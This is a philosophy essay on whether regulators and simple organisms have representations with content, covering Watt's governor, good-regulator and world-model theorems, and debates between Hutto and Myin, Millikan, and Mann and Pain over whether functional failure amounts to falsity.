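A steam engine speeds up when its load drops and slows down when its load grows. James Watt kept the speed steady with the centrifugal governor, a device that millers already used in windmills. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle at a proportional speed, and the governor's two weighted arms hang from the spindle on hinges. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, partly closing the valve as the arms rise and opening it again as they fall.

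James Clerk Maxwell's equation for the arms is

$$\frac{d^2\varphi}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\varphi\,\sin\varphi - \frac{g}{l}\sin\varphi - r\,\frac{d\varphi}{dt}$$

Here φ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the engine's speed, n is the number of spindle turns per engine turn, l is the length of the arms, g is the strength of gravity and r is the friction in the hinges. The three terms on the right describe the spin throwing the arms outwards, gravity pulling them down and friction slowing them. If n is 1 and the arms are half a metre long, the arms settle at about 60° when the engine runs at 60 turns a minute, and at about 66° when it runs at 66.

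In 1995 Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to support a view of the mind that he later summed up with the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998). He contrasted it with an imaginary computer that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve and then moves it. The computer would contain a symbol for the speed, but he argued that the governor represents nothing.

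Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. He and van Gelder agree that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it. But van Gelder points out that ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that they don't need the word, because they already describe the arms as standing in for the speed. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle that could.

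Van Gelder also argues that a correlation between arm angle and engine speed wouldn't be enough for representation, and that strictly there isn't even a correlation, because the arms lag behind. If the engine jumps from 60 to 66 turns a minute, the arms stay for a moment at 60°, the angle for the old speed. Bechtel agrees that correlation isn't enough and says representation depends on how the valve uses the angle. He doesn't see the lag as a problem, since a representation can be wrong. He borrows Millikan's point that an alarm for radiation leaks would still represent leaks even if there were never a leak and it gave only false alarms.

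The equation supports him. At the moment of the jump, the arms are accelerating outwards at about 3.6 radians per second squared. Anyone who measured their angle, velocity and acceleration could solve the equation for ω and get 66 turns a minute, the true speed. That combination never lags behind the speed, so if it were the representation, it couldn't be wrong while the equation held. But the linkage responds only to the angle. If the representation is whichever state the valve uses, it is the angle, which can be wrong.

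Van Gelder's deepest objection is that representation is "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool". The arm angle and the engine speed continually determine each other, and he thinks this relationship is too subtle to describe as one standing in for the other. Bechtel thinks the two descriptions are compatible, because the arms can stand in for the speed by being coupled to it and can then help to change it.

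Bechtel seems right that coupling doesn't rule out representation, but his account still allows a system to regulate without a model. His case for representation relies on the function that the angle of the governor's arms has for the valve, and he explains functions by biological or social selection. A governor that came together by accident in a swamp would keep an engine just as steady, but on this account its arms would represent nothing.

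His account does allow for error. If the drive to the spindle slips, the engine may run at 80 turns a minute while the arms sit at the angle they have when it runs at 60. The angle is then false about the engine's speed. It is still accurate about the spindle's speed, so whether the angle counts as false depends on what Watt meant it to indicate.

The equations can also support quite different descriptions. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) reinterprets the governor in terms of active inference, the framework that Kiverstein and colleagues applied to pendulums.

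### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved that regulators must make models, but they proved something much weaker. They concluded that a brain, so far as it succeeds efficiently in keeping its owner alive, must form models of its environment. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, also go beyond what was proved when they restate the theorem as saying that a good regulator "must contain a good approximation" of the system.

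Conant and Ashby consider a set of events in the system, a set of actions the regulator can take, and a fixed rule that determines the outcome of each pair of event and action. In their example of a hunter and a pheasant, the bird's flight is part of the system, the regulator is in the hunter's brain, and a good outcome is a hit. They assume that each event has a fixed probability. A regulator is then just a list of probabilities, one for each action given each event. It succeeds if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which means making them as predictable as possible.

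Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild. On mild days a house stays at 20 °C with the heating off. On cold days the high setting gives 20 °C and the low setting gives 18 °C, and the regulator uses each at random with equal probability. The house is then at 20 °C on three quarters of days and at 18 °C on the rest, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.81 bits. If the regulator used the high setting on three cold days out of four, the entropy would fall to 0.54 bits. If it always used the high setting on cold days, the entropy would be zero.

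The proof extends this reasoning to every case. If a regulator responds to an event by randomly choosing between actions with different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more common overall. So an optimal regulator never mixes such actions, though it may mix actions that have the same outcome, such as turning on a gas heater or an electric one when both give 20 °C. Conant and Ashby simplify the regulator by keeping one of these actions and dropping the others. Its action is then a function of the event, and they call this function a model.

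Conant and Ashby acknowledge that a regulator that chooses between the two heaters by tossing a coin is just as successful and isn't a model in their sense, but they call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Their theorem therefore covers only the simplest of the best regulators, although their paper is titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System".

Even then, the "model" may contain no information about the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the function can assign the same action to every state. If a cellar stays at 12 °C whatever the weather as long as its door is shut, a regulator that always keeps the door shut is optimal. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this regulator models the weather, even though nothing about it varies with the weather.

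Their measure of success also leaves out the target. Entropy is zero whenever the outcome never varies, so a room that always stays at 17 °C is as well regulated as one that always stays at 20 °C. The household under the lamp could not use this measure to show that their room was at the wrong temperature.

Conant and Ashby distinguish between two ways of regulating, one of which looks more like having a model. A centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. But when a stream of icy air hits the cow's skin, its temperature rises without falling first, because its nervous system has responded to the cause of the cooling. The theorem applies to both mechanisms, so it doesn't show that good regulators anticipate anything, even though it is natural to say that the cow anticipated the cold in the second case.

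A function from events to actions can't be false. Suppose a faulty controller heats the house on mild days and leaves the heating off on cold ones. It regulates badly, but its actions are still a function of the weather, and that function doesn't misrepresent the weather. Such a function is a model that belongs to the system, since anyone who lists the same events and actions will find the same one, but a system can have this kind of model without having content.

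### Reading beliefs into a regulator

Artificial-life researchers have built many agents that perform tasks with no obvious model inside, such as Beer's agent that catches circles. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a different notion of a model to prove a result that also covers these agents. They treat an agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that change in discrete steps. At each step the agent's state determines its action, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response.

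To judge whether the agent regulates, we choose a "good set" of combined states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty group of states that the system never leaves once it enters. Virgo and colleagues call this group a regulating set.

A simplified thermostat, for example, is either heating or off. In each ten-minute step, the room warms by 1 °C if the thermostat is heating and cools by 1 °C if it is off. The thermostat then starts heating if the room is at 19 °C or below, turns off if it is at 21 °C or above, and stays as it is at 20 °C. The good set contains every state in which the room is from 19 °C to 21 °C.

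| Thermostat now | Room now | Room after ten minutes | Thermostat after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 19 °C | 20 °C | Heating |
| Heating | 20 °C | 21 °C | Off |
| Off | 21 °C | 20 °C | Off |
| Off | 20 °C | 19 °C | Heating |

Each row leads to the next and the last leads back to the first, so these four combinations form a regulating set.

We can now interpret the thermostat as having beliefs. When it is in a given state, we take it to believe that the room is in one of the conditions that accompany that state in the regulating set. When it is heating, it "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is off, it "believes" the room is at 20 or 21 °C.

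Virgo and colleagues require such beliefs to change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who believes that the room is at 19 °C or 20 °C and heats it for ten minutes can infer that it will then be at 20 °C or 21 °C. If the sensor then shows 20 °C, she can conclude that the room is at 20 °C. The thermostat stays in its heating state, so we again interpret it as believing "19 °C or 20 °C". This is less precise than her belief, but the definition allows an agent to forget.

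The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when we can interpret it in this way as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently and imply that its goal is always met. Its "goal" is whatever the good set requires. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent is simple or that it observes everything about its environment.

The good set can also concern the agent's own state, such as its body temperature or whether it is still alive, so viability is one possible standard. Because the beliefs are still about the environment, Virgo and colleagues conclude, informally, that every good regulator of itself must have a model of its environment.

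This is a weaker case against success without content than it sounds, because a system needs very little to count as having the beliefs. Suppose a bacterium swims straight towards a lasting supply of sugar, uses one unit of energy a minute, refills when it arrives and dies if it runs out. It will survive if it has more units left than minutes to go. If we choose the largest possible regulating set, we must interpret a bacterium with three units left as believing that sugar is less than three minutes away, and one with a single unit left as believing that sugar is less than a minute away.

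Such a belief can be false. If the sugar is ten minutes away, the bacterium with three units has a false belief, and it will die. But the largest regulating set contains every state from which the system will stay in the good set forever, so with that set, a belief is false only if the system has already left the good set or is bound to leave it. Calling the bacterium's belief false is then just another way of saying that the bacterium will fail, so we could drop the belief and keep the notion of failure without losing anything.

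Virgo and colleagues accept that some models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so we can interpret it as always believing that the door and its surroundings are in the regulating set, but they don't think we have to take this interpretation seriously. A detective, by contrast, questions witnesses and rules out suspects, so a model of the case would reflect how her knowledge changes. Many systems fall between the two. For this reason, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must begin by building a model.

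They also insist that an observer chooses the boundary of the agent, its good set, its regulating set and the environment its beliefs are about, which need not be the real one. Suppose a lamp makes the simplified thermostat's sensor read 3 °C too high, so that the room moves between 16 °C and 18 °C. An observer who leaves out the lamp can still interpret the heating state as the false belief that the room is at 19 °C or 20 °C. The owner with the wine, who knows about the lamp and wants the room to be between 16 °C and 18 °C, can interpret the same state as the true belief that the room is at 16 °C or 17 °C.

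So the model can be false, and a change of interpretation can make it true again without any change to the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, and that an interpreter can't assign just any beliefs. But the patterns allow both interpretations, so something else would have to make one of them correct.

### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues look for a model that an agent must have learned from its environment. Unlike a governor, their agent can pursue many goals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which every state can be reached from every other and the probability of each change stays fixed. The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of smaller goals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth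 is the length of the longest sequence.

They don't assume that the agent is rational or that it plans. They assume only that, for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From this they prove that its policy determines the probability P of each transition in the environment, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

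The proof shows how to recover these probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70 per cent of the time. We tell it to push the door ten times and let it choose between two goals, having the door open at most r times or more than r times. If r is 6, the robot should aim for more than six openings, which has a 65 per cent chance. If r is 7, it should aim for seven or fewer, which has a 62 per cent chance. Richens and colleagues show how to tell from a robot's actions which goal it is pursuing. A perfect robot switches goals when r reaches 7, so we can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten.

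Longer goals allow a more accurate estimate. For a probability of 0.7, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent with goals up to depth 101. The same limit applies to an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if its goals go up to depth 1,001.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

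The theorem doesn't cover all successful systems, and it allows that simple ones may succeed without a model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the very next step while its policy carries no information about the probabilities. A governor or a thermostat isn't the kind of agent they describe, because it has one fixed job and takes no instructions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything and to somewhat less general agents, but these still have to achieve a range of goals.

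Unlike the bacterium's belief, this model can be false in a way that explains a failure. Suppose somebody oils the door so that it opens 95 per cent of the time, but the robot doesn't adjust its policy. The procedure still gives 0.7. Offered the choice with r at 7, the robot still aims for seven or fewer openings, which has about a 1 per cent chance of success, although the alternative would succeed 99 per cent of the time. It chooses badly because its policy fits how the door behaved before it was oiled. It could still succeed by luck, so having the wrong odds isn't the same as failing.

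The theorem doesn't cover the robot after the oiling, because it guarantees an accurate model only for a competent agent. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that allows for error. If an agent acts almost as well as possible according to its own model of the world, the procedure recovers that model, however badly it fits the real world. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model.

The policy contains the model in the sense that anyone who applies the procedure with the same goals and states gets the same answer. But applying the procedure requires knowing what the goals are. Suppose a robot facing the original door behaves as though the door opened three times in ten. It may have the odds wrong, or it may have them right but treat every instruction about openings as one about failures to open. Its policy fits both descriptions. The theorem rules out the second by assuming that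 the robot is good at the goals we think we are giving it, which presupposes what the instructions mean to the robot.

The policy also does not determine which door the 0.7 is about. The figure is false of the door now that it has been oiled, but true of the door as it was last week, when the robot learned to push it. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

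## Is a state that works properly thereby accurate?

On Millikan's account, a frog's signal is false when a shadow sets it off. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept nearly everything in that account. They agree that frogs have the signal because it helped their ancestors catch food, that its function is to guide the tongue, and that something has gone wrong when the tongue catches nothing. But they deny that the signal is false, because they think a state can fail to perform its function without misrepresenting anything.

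### The hard problem of content

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Hutto and Myin named this difficulty the hard problem of content. The problem is to explain how a state could be true or false using only things that the natural sciences already recognise. Their *Evolving Enactivism* (2017) considers covariance, structural similarity and biological function as possible solutions. The number of rings in a tree covaries with its age, and the cracks in a dried-up puddle might have the same structure as the streets of some town. But covariance and similarity provide no standard, since failing to match the streets of another town doesn't make the cracks a bad map of it. Hutto and Myin grant that a function does provide a standard, but deny that it is a standard of truth.

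A door key makes their view plausible. A key's function is to open a lock, and a locksmith cuts its notches to correspond to the pins inside. A badly cut key fails. So a key has a function, is supposed to correspond to something and can go wrong, yet nobody would call a badly cut key false.

In a passage that Mann and Pain quote, Hutto and Myin accept that certain things in the world reliably cause a state like the frog's signal, that the state tends to produce certain effects, and that selection favoured it for both. They argue that a state could have all these properties and still have only the function of guiding the animal's responses. To have content, it would need the function of representing that "things stand thus and so", a phrase from Charles Travis.

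They have two main reasons for thinking that the signal has no content. One is that we can explain the frog's behaviour completely without content. Once we know what triggers the signal, what it does to the tongue and how this helped earlier frogs feed, they think that calling the signal true or false explains nothing further. The other is that truth requires people to hold themselves to standards beyond themselves, which they learn to do through shared practices.

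The argument from explanation is weaker than it looks. We can also explain a particular snap nerve by nerve without mentioning functions, but Hutto and Myin don't conclude that frogs have none. They accept functions because functions help explain why frogs have such nerves. A defender of content can likewise say that truth and falsity help explain why some snaps succeed and others fail.

### Aiming without describing

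Hutto and Myin propose to keep the functional part of teleosemantics and drop the content. They call what remains teleosemiotics and use it to explain Ur-intentionality, the most basic way of being directed at things. What a frog's snap is aimed at depends on what its ancestors' snaps caught. The snap can miss, so it has a standard to meet. But the frog doesn't take its target to be a fly, food, or anything else, and "where there is no take, there is no mistake", as Soutif and Márquez (2021) put the idea in *On Ur-intentionality*.

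Hutto and Myin think this settles the argument over whether the frog's signal means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". We would have to choose between these descriptions only if the frog represented its target under a description. If the frog just aims at the thing itself, all three can be true of the target.

How we describe the frog's target doesn't matter as long as the descriptions apply to the same things. But a shadow on bare stone is small, dark and moving without being food. A frog that snaps at it has missed if its target was food, but not if its target was anything small, dark and moving. Hutto and Myin want to say that a snap can miss, so they too need a reason to prefer one description. Millikan and Neander's disagreement about what the signal means therefore also applies to what the snap is aimed at.

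Other philosophers who reject content in basic minds describe the standard differently. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, give the example of a girl who has just learned to ride a bicycle. She turns a corner without thinking about her posture, but she feels when her grip on the situation is slipping and immediately corrects it. They say that she, like other animals, is sensitive to whether her grip is adequate, and that this differs from being sensitive to truth. That seems right about an ordinary wobble. But suppose an ear infection makes her feel that she is leaning left when she is upright, so she steers into a hedge. Her grip is poor, but the natural explanation is that her sense of balance was inaccurate about which way she was leaning.

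### Useful but inaccurate

Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla have also argued that working well is different from being accurate. According to Mann and Pain, Burge (2010) distinguishes biological explanations, which concern what a sensory state registers and what it is for, from psychological explanations, which concern accuracy. He still holds that basic perception has content, and argues that the science of early vision already treats accuracy as a central property of visual states. But he thinks accuracy should not be understood in terms of biological function.

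Rescorla (2013) discusses functioning isomorphisms, a term he takes from Gallistel for correspondences that a system has by design and uses to guide its behaviour. A honeybee's dance, for example, corresponds to the location of food, and other bees use the dance to get there. Rescorla accepts that such a correspondence can fail, but says that anyone who thinks this is enough for truth conditions has to show why.

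In an imaginary rabbit, one state of the visual system usually occurs when something is 20 metres away. When a burrow sets off this state, the rabbit runs 20 metres and dives in. But a fox sets it off when still 30 metres away, so the rabbit bolts early. Selection has favoured this bias because a rabbit that bolts early misses only a little grass, while one that bolts late gets killed. Every part of the rabbit is working properly, yet it still seems to be wrong about the fox by 10 metres.

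Someone who identifies a state's content with what its consumers need can resist this. They could say that the machinery for escaping uses the state differently from the machinery for reaching burrows, so the state means "30 metres" when a fox causes it and the rabbit has made no error. This is consistent, but it makes it hard to count a useful bias as a bias. Mendelovici had a similar complaint about colour. A simpler explanation of how the rabbit sees distance is that the state always means "20 metres", which is false but useful when a fox causes it.

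### Signals made for use

Mann and Pain reply that Hutto and Myin conflate the demand that a state with content can be true or false with the demand that it represents things in a particular way, or under a particular description. Mann and Pain argue that teleosemantics meets the first demand and doesn't have to meet the second.

They agree that adding a function to a correlation doesn't turn it into content, and concede that this may be a problem for Dretske and Neander. But they say Millikan's account does something different. They distinguish cues from signals. Tree rings are a cue to a tree's age. Someone can misread them, but the rings can't go wrong, because the tree doesn't produce them for anybody to use. A signal, by contrast, has a sender whose job is to make it correspond to the world in the way its receiver needs.

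Automatic headlights on a car work similarly. A sensor sends a signal that is supposed to correspond to how dark it is outside, and the lamps brighten to match. If the lamps stay dim on a dark road, the reason may be that the signal didn't correspond to the darkness. For Mann and Pain, a signal's truth condition is the state of affairs it is supposed to correspond to. The signal is true when that state of affairs obtains, and if the receiver fails, it can be because the signal was false.

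Mann and Pain also challenge Burge and Rescorla to say what more is needed for a condition to be a truth condition, if a signal is supposed to meet it, can fail to meet it, and can meet it by accident. They say that neither critic gives a clear answer.

The door key is a possible answer, because it too is supposed to correspond to something and can fail to. The locksmith seems to be a sender, and whoever turns the key a receiver. One could reply that the key works by touching the pins it corresponds to, while the frog's signal has to guide the tongue towards a fly that isn't touching the nerve. On this view, a state with a truth condition has to stand in for something that isn't acting on the receiver. This restriction seems sensible, but it adds a requirement beyond correspondence and design, and Rescorla could say he was asking for that sort of addition.

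Mann and Pain explain the demand for descriptions with the story of Fred, who reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died and is mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a well-loved neighbour, has died, and he is upset. Fred doesn't know that Twain and Clemens are the same man. Both beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances, so it seems that something besides a truth condition must explain why they affect him differently. Philosophers in the tradition of Gottlob Frege say that each belief presents the man in a different way, and that the way it presents him is part of its content.

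Richard Kimberly Heck and Millikan explain the difference between Fred's two beliefs without adding to their content. Fred has two mental files ("unicepts", in Millikan's terms) on one man, and only one is connected to his memories of his neighbour. He added the news of the man's death to the Twain file in the morning and to the Clemens file in the afternoon. Whether or not this solution works, the story supports Mann and Pain's decision to separate the two demands. Fred's beliefs present the man differently, but they can't differ in truth value, so if the man turns out to be alive, both are false.

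Soutif and Márquez think that even animals need something like a description. They imagine a dog, Fido, who chases a cat called Tibby up a tree because he mistakes her for her twin sister Tabby, whom he usually chases. "Fido is chasing Tabby" is false of the cat in the tree, but it captures something about how things are for Fido. If so, Hutto and Myin can't describe him just by listing the things he is aimed at. Mann and Pain could say that Tibby has activated Fido's file on Tabby. That would be a mistake about which cat she is, and it wouldn't require any descriptions.

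### Is the disagreement only about words?

Mann and Pain raise the worry that this is a verbal dispute. Both sides agree about the frog's eye, its tongue, its ancestors and the correspondence that a successful snap depends on. When that correspondence is missing, one side says the signal is false and the other says the frog has missed its target.

Soutif and Márquez offer a test case that one side can describe and the other can't. Fido barks up a tree with no cat in it. Nothing is broken in his eyes or brain, and his prey-catching system has failed to do its job. But they say this description leaves out his perceptual error, which is what needs explaining. His prey-catching system would also have failed if he had been right about the cat but unable to reach her.

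| What happens | Does Fido catch the cat? | Does his state correspond to the world? |
|---|---|---|
| The cat is on a low branch | Yes | Yes |
| The cat is on a high branch | No | Yes |
| The tree is empty | No | No |
| The tree is empty, but the cat runs out of a hedge into his jaws | Yes | No |

The middle two rows are both failures, but only the empty tree involves an error of perception. Hutto and Myin can distinguish them because they hold that an animal's success, when it isn't an accident, depends on a correspondence between its states and its surroundings. That correspondence was missing in the case of the empty tree and present in the other. But then they need everything in the right-hand column. They use a missing correspondence to explain Fido's failure just as Mann and Pain use falsity, and it is hard to see what they gain by avoiding that word.

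A discussion under Hutto and Myin's post about Ur-intentionality followed the same pattern. The neuroscientist Eric Thomson described songbirds that listen to an adult's song when young and may not sing until months later. They sing badly at first, then gradually match the song they heard, but deafened birds never do. Thomson said the bird must store a representation of the song and compare its own singing with it. Myin replied that the adult's song changes the young bird's brain, and these changes later shape its singing. He thought talk of stored information added nothing. Thomson answered that the systematic covariation Myin relied on simply is information.

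They seem to agree on what happens in the bird, but the example contains two possible errors that are easy to confuse. The bird's singing may not match what it has stored, and what it has stored may not match the adult's song. The bird detects and corrects the first error, and in this role what it has stored works like an instruction. If noise from a passing lorry had distorted the original lesson, the bird would learn to reproduce the distorted song perfectly and would detect no error, although its memory of the adult's song was inaccurate. To explain why this bird sings oddly, a neuroscientist would have to mention the mismatch between its memory and the adult's song, whatever she calls it.

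A more substantial question is whether a state can be false if the system can't find out. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, is concerned with representations whose failures count as failures within the system's own organisation, not just for an observer who compares the system with the world. The frog's signal and the bird's distorted memory may both fail to meet that requirement. If Hutto and Myin mean that truth requires this much, Mann and Pain could deny it, and the dispute isn't verbal. But Hutto and Myin would then have shown only that frogs lack a demanding sort of content, which leaves open whether a signal could be inaccurate in some simpler way.

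Some philosophers try to avoid the issue by treating content as a tool. Soutif and Márquez argue that scientists may explain behaviour by ascribing content without first saying what content is, as they have done with genes and quarks. In a dissertation, Goncalves likewise treats content as a useful device for building models, and claims that this dissolves the hard problem. This may be good advice for scientists. But if content is only a device, then whether Fido was wrong about the tree depends on which model somebody finds useful, rather than on Fido and the tree, as it should.

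### From success to truth

The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested a way to define truth in terms of success. In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), he imagined a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. We could say the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous if avoiding them is useful exactly when they are poisonous. Its belief is then true if they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed this into a general theory in *Success Semantics* (1990). On his view, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it prompts will fulfil the desires behind them.

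Suppose Fred wants a beer and goes to the fridge because he believes there is beer in it. He will succeed only if the beer is there and the door opens. To separate the beer's role from the door's, we have to consider other actions that the same belief could prompt. If Fred wants to impress a guest, he will offer her a beer before going to the kitchen. If he wants to know how many bottles are left for the party, he will put the fridge on his list of places to count. The door matters differently to these actions, but they all depend on there being beer in the fridge.

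The guarantee holds only if everything else Fred acts on is also true. A jammed door can stop him even if he has never thought about doors. We could say he believes the door will open, but then we would have to add a belief for each other thing that could go wrong. The frog's signal raised a similar problem, since it looked as if it might have to mean that there was no crow nearby.

A deeper problem is that Whyte's definition explains what beliefs are about by assuming that we already know what desires are about. If Fred comes back with lemonade, his trip has failed only because he wanted beer. Bertrand Russell proposed, roughly, that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. Wittgenstein objected that if a punch in the stomach took away my appetite for an apple, then the punch would be what I had wanted. Whyte later tried to exclude such cases by appealing to what normally satisfies a desire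 and rewards the behaviour it caused. But this needs an account of what is normal, and Dretske and Fodor had similar trouble in accounting for ideal conditions.

The alternative is to start with a creature that has needs but no desires with content. Suppose there is always water on exactly one side of a small creature, and it has an internal switch with two positions, A and B. When it is thirsty, position A sends it left. When it is ready to build a nest, which has to be dry, position A sends it right. Going left to drink succeeds if the water is on the left, and so does going right to nest, because the right side is then dry. The two opposite movements succeed under the same condition, so we can take that condition as the content of position A.

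In this example, the success conditions can be specified first, because they depend on what the creature needs and not on what it represents. The example also gives a reason to single out one condition. Oxygen is excluded, as it was for the frog, and only the side the water is on determines which position will lead the creature to the right place. A frog's signal has a single use, so there is less basis for distinguishing the fly from everything else the snap depends on.

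Success semantics therefore can't start from Fred's desires without assuming content, but it can start from functions or needs, in which case any doubts we have about those apply to it too. Hutto and Myin could still say that the switch corresponds to the water without being true or false. But when the switch sticks and the creature goes thirsty one day and nests in a puddle the next, a single mismatch explains both failures. Explaining failures in this way is much of what we ordinarily use the idea of a false belief for.

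### Is directedness special to living things?

Hutto and Myin think functions give a frog less than truth but more than mere causation. Abramova and Villalobos (2015) think even this is too much. In *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, a reply to a paper by Hutto and Glenda Satne, they agree that it is better to look for the origins of content than to reduce it to something else. But they argue that Ur-intentionality can't be the starting point, because its two main features are either too common or not really there.

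Living things respond to some things and not others, but this feature is not unique to them. A bacterium takes in sugar but not table salt, and water mixes with wine but not with oil. One could reply that the bacterium survives the encounter, while the water stops being what it was. But an iron bowl reacts selectively with damp air and is still a bowl after it rusts. If we require the system to keep itself going by its own activity, we exclude the bowl but include flames and stars. Abramova and Villalobos ask for a principled reason to stop at living things.

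The other feature is directedness. Abramova and Villalobos draw on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who noted that a pendulum always returns to the centre whichever way we push it. A medieval scientist might have said that it seeks the centre, but we don't say this because we know about gravity. Animals have many more variables to keep steady, their variables affect one another, and some of their feedback mechanisms adjust others. Unlike a pendulum, they also fall apart if they stop exchanging energy and matter with their environment. Abramova and Villalobos think that this makes animals look far more purposeful than pendulums, but that the purpose is still only an appearance. They compare it to the sun's apparent movement around the earth, which we naturally see even though it isn't part of the solar system.

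They say the same about an animal's being directed at its surroundings. The animal's movements and what it senses affect each other in a causal loop. Following the biologist Humberto Maturana, they say we see the animal as directed outwards because we observe it from the part of the loop outside its body. An observer in the gap between two of its nerve cells could equally treat that gap as the world and everything else as directed towards it.

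These arguments are effective against anyone who finds purpose in a system's tendency to return to some state, but less effective against selected functions. A pendulum has no ancestors that left more offspring because they returned to the centre, and neither a bowl nor a star has a history anything like the frog's, which is real rather than apparent. Abramova and Villalobos insist that an animal's present structure determines everything it does, but Neander could agree, since she doesn't claim that selected functions have causal powers of their own.

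The loop is also less symmetrical than they suggest. If it breaks, the animal starves but the pond is still there. This difference comes from their own account of living things and doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. It may not be enough for aiming at something, but it is a reason to treat the loop as the animal's way of dealing with the pond rather than the pond's way of dealing with the animal. There is no such reason in the case of a thermostat and its room, since both would survive a broken switch.

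### Solved long ago?

Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, thinks that the problem is real but that philosophers solved it decades ago. He agrees with Hutto and Myin that covariance isn't content, partly because it runs in both directions. A tree's age covaries with its rings as much as the rings do with its age, but the age doesn't represent the rings. He objects that hardly anyone ever thought covariance was content.

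Miłkowski takes Dretske's 1986 theory as an example. When a gauge's needle indicates that the tank is full, it indicates something about a particular tank, that it is full. Miłkowski says that this already has the form of a statement, with a subject and a predicate. It lacks only the possibility of being false, which Dretske added by appealing to the function of indicating. When the needle fails in that function, its content is what it would have indicated had it succeeded.

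This shows how a state can have a function and a truth condition without appealing to language. But Dretske's theory leaves open which truth condition a state has, as the case of the bacteria that follow a magnet to their deaths showed, and Miłkowski allows that the theory has other faults. Mann and Pain also don't defend theories of this kind, which start with correlation and add a function. The two replies to Hutto and Myin agree that the problem has been solved, but they rely on different solutions.

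Miłkowski's other argument is that Hutto and Myin have a double standard. They accept that sentences can be true or false, and they have to, because anyone who says that nothing is true can't claim that this is true. Yet philosophers are no closer to a complete theory of truth for ordinary language than for mental states. Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages and held that his definition didn't work for natural ones. In both cases, we can give the truth conditions of simple examples but lack a general account. Miłkowski concludes that Hutto and Myin should either allow content in basic minds or deny it to sentences too.

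They reply that content can't be explained by covariance and biological function alone, but that the problem may be manageable for people who also draw on anthropology and developmental psychology, which study how people teach, correct and imitate one another. This is a fair answer as long as these practices contribute something besides more functions. Mann and Pain point out that cultural evolution can produce functions too. If a practice of making claims is only another set of habits that people kept because they were useful, Hutto and Myin's objection to the frog's signal applies to it as well.

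## Is a functional standard a genuine "ought", or does that take a rule and a community?

People expect one another to withdraw claims that turn out to be false, but nobody expects this of a frog. Some philosophers think this difference matters more than anything in the frog's history, because they take being wrong to mean doing something one ought not to do. We say that a heart ought to pump, but this "ought" may have little in common with the one in "you ought to keep your promises".

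### Does a defective heart give anyone a reason?

Most defenders of teleosemantics agree that a functional standard differs from a genuine "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that we can't infer what anyone ought to do from a part's function without further premises. On their reading, "the heart ought to pump" means only that pumping is the effect for which selection favoured hearts. A tapeworm with hooks too weak to grip the gut has defective hooks, but nobody has a reason to mend them. A vet who neuters a cat stops healthy organs from performing their function, but most people think she has done nothing wrong.

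A torn valve usually gives a surgeon a reason to operate, but that reason comes from the patient's wish to live. Papineau (1999) mentions this sort of "ought" in *Normativity and Judgement*: you ought to tune your car well if you want it to go fast. Someone who doesn't care about speed can ignore the advice.

One could object that this changes the subject. We asked how a system could be wrong, and the answer is that a part isn't doing what similar parts did for its owner's ancestors, which shows that the part is different but not that it is at fault. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, sets out this objection at length but rejects it. Critics such as Paul Sheldon Davies think talk of purposes in nature is at best a useful way for us to think. An effect doesn't become a purpose just by figuring in an explanation. The Moon's gravity explains the tides, for example, but nobody believes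 it is there to raise them. William James, whom Bauer quotes, complained in 1890 that followers of Darwin treat survival as "a sort of actual should-be", even though an animal's organs are indifferent to whether it lives.

James's complaint doesn't affect the descriptive reading, which doesn't include the claim that survival is good. Bauer raises a harder point on the critics' behalf. Human standards affect what people do, but a standard that comes from past selection doesn't affect which animals survive. That is true, but a standard doesn't have to be a cause. Whether a runner has beaten her mother's best time depends on a race from thirty years ago, even though that race doesn't slow her down today.

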